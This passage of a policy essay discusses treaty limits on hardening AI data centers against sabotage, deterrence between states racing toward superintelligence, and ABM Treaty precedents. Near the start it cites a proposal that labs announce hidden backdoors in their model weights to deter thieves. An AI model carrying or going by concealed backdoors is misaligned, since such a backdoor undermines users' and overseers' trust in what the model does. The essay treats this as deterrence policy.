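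A rival might accept better theft protection in exchange for concessions such as inspections or a promise to share some of the technology's benefits. Otherwise, it would have little reason to sign an agreement that mostly helps the country with the best models.

A lab can also discourage theft without blocking entry. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies announce they have put hidden backdoors in their weights. A thief could not be sure whether this was true, and might hesitate to use the model for anything important.

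### A state may refuse to stay exposed

Governments may see little reason to agree to leave their most valuable computers open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it keeps open the chance of winning.

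The ABM Treaty shows that governments will sometimes agree to remain vulnerable to attack, even by nuclear weapons. But the two superpowers were already vulnerable in 1972, and neither could expect to change that by building more defenses. A country with a clear lead in AI might think it could finish a hardened site, and then a superintelligence, before its rival reacted. It would gain much less from an agreement than its rival would.

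The rival has some leverage even without an agreement. The commenter notes that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data center during construction, which takes years, so the threat would have time to work. If the leading country believes the threat, it would give up little by accepting a formal limit, since it could not have finished the data center anyway.

Limits on construction cannot address threats of retaliation, which the commenter calls "effective hardening". In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, according to Wildeford and Delaney. A rival might not dare to attack a data center protected by such a threat, even if the building had a thin roof, an exposed cooling plant and a perfect inspection record. The two states would have to deal with these threats separately, for example by agreeing in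 advance which responses to the sabotage of an AI project they would consider excessive.

Governments that won't sign a treaty could still make matching declarations about their plans. In 1997 Russia wanted to ban certain missile defenses and the United States refused, but both were willing to declare that they had no plans for them. One joint statement, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), covered land-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometers a second. Two states could similarly declare each year that they have no plans for underground data centers. Either could change its mind, but failing to renew the declaration would warn the other.

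### Terrorists and drones justify some hardening

Any data center owner near a war now has a strong case for protecting the site. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026), which isn't about a race to superintelligence, urges policymakers to consider protecting the physical infrastructure of data centers. A government that left a site open to a terrorist's truck bomb for the sake of strategic stability would have trouble justifying that decision after an attack.

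The thresholds in the schedule are meant to allow for this. Nets, jammers, half a meter of concrete and a blast rating of 50 kilopascals would protect against many small drones and truck bombs while leaving a superpower's missiles about as effective as before. But the rival could no longer use small drones itself.

But these weapons will improve. If a terrorist group acquires drones that can carry 50 kilograms of explosive through a thin roof, owners will ask for thicker roofs, and the gap between protection from terrorists and protection from superpowers will shrink. The ABM Treaty provided for a review every five years, which would be much too slow here. A yearly review could raise the limits as threats grew, as long as the outcome test still applied to the cooling plant.

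Some states will have to choose between a weaker limit and none. The ABM Treaty let a country withdraw six months after giving notice. If a limit on roof thickness had the same terms, an owner could add 1.5 meters of concrete in the five months after withdrawal. A rival would have less than a year to respond, so it may prefer to accept a thicker roof and keep the inspections.
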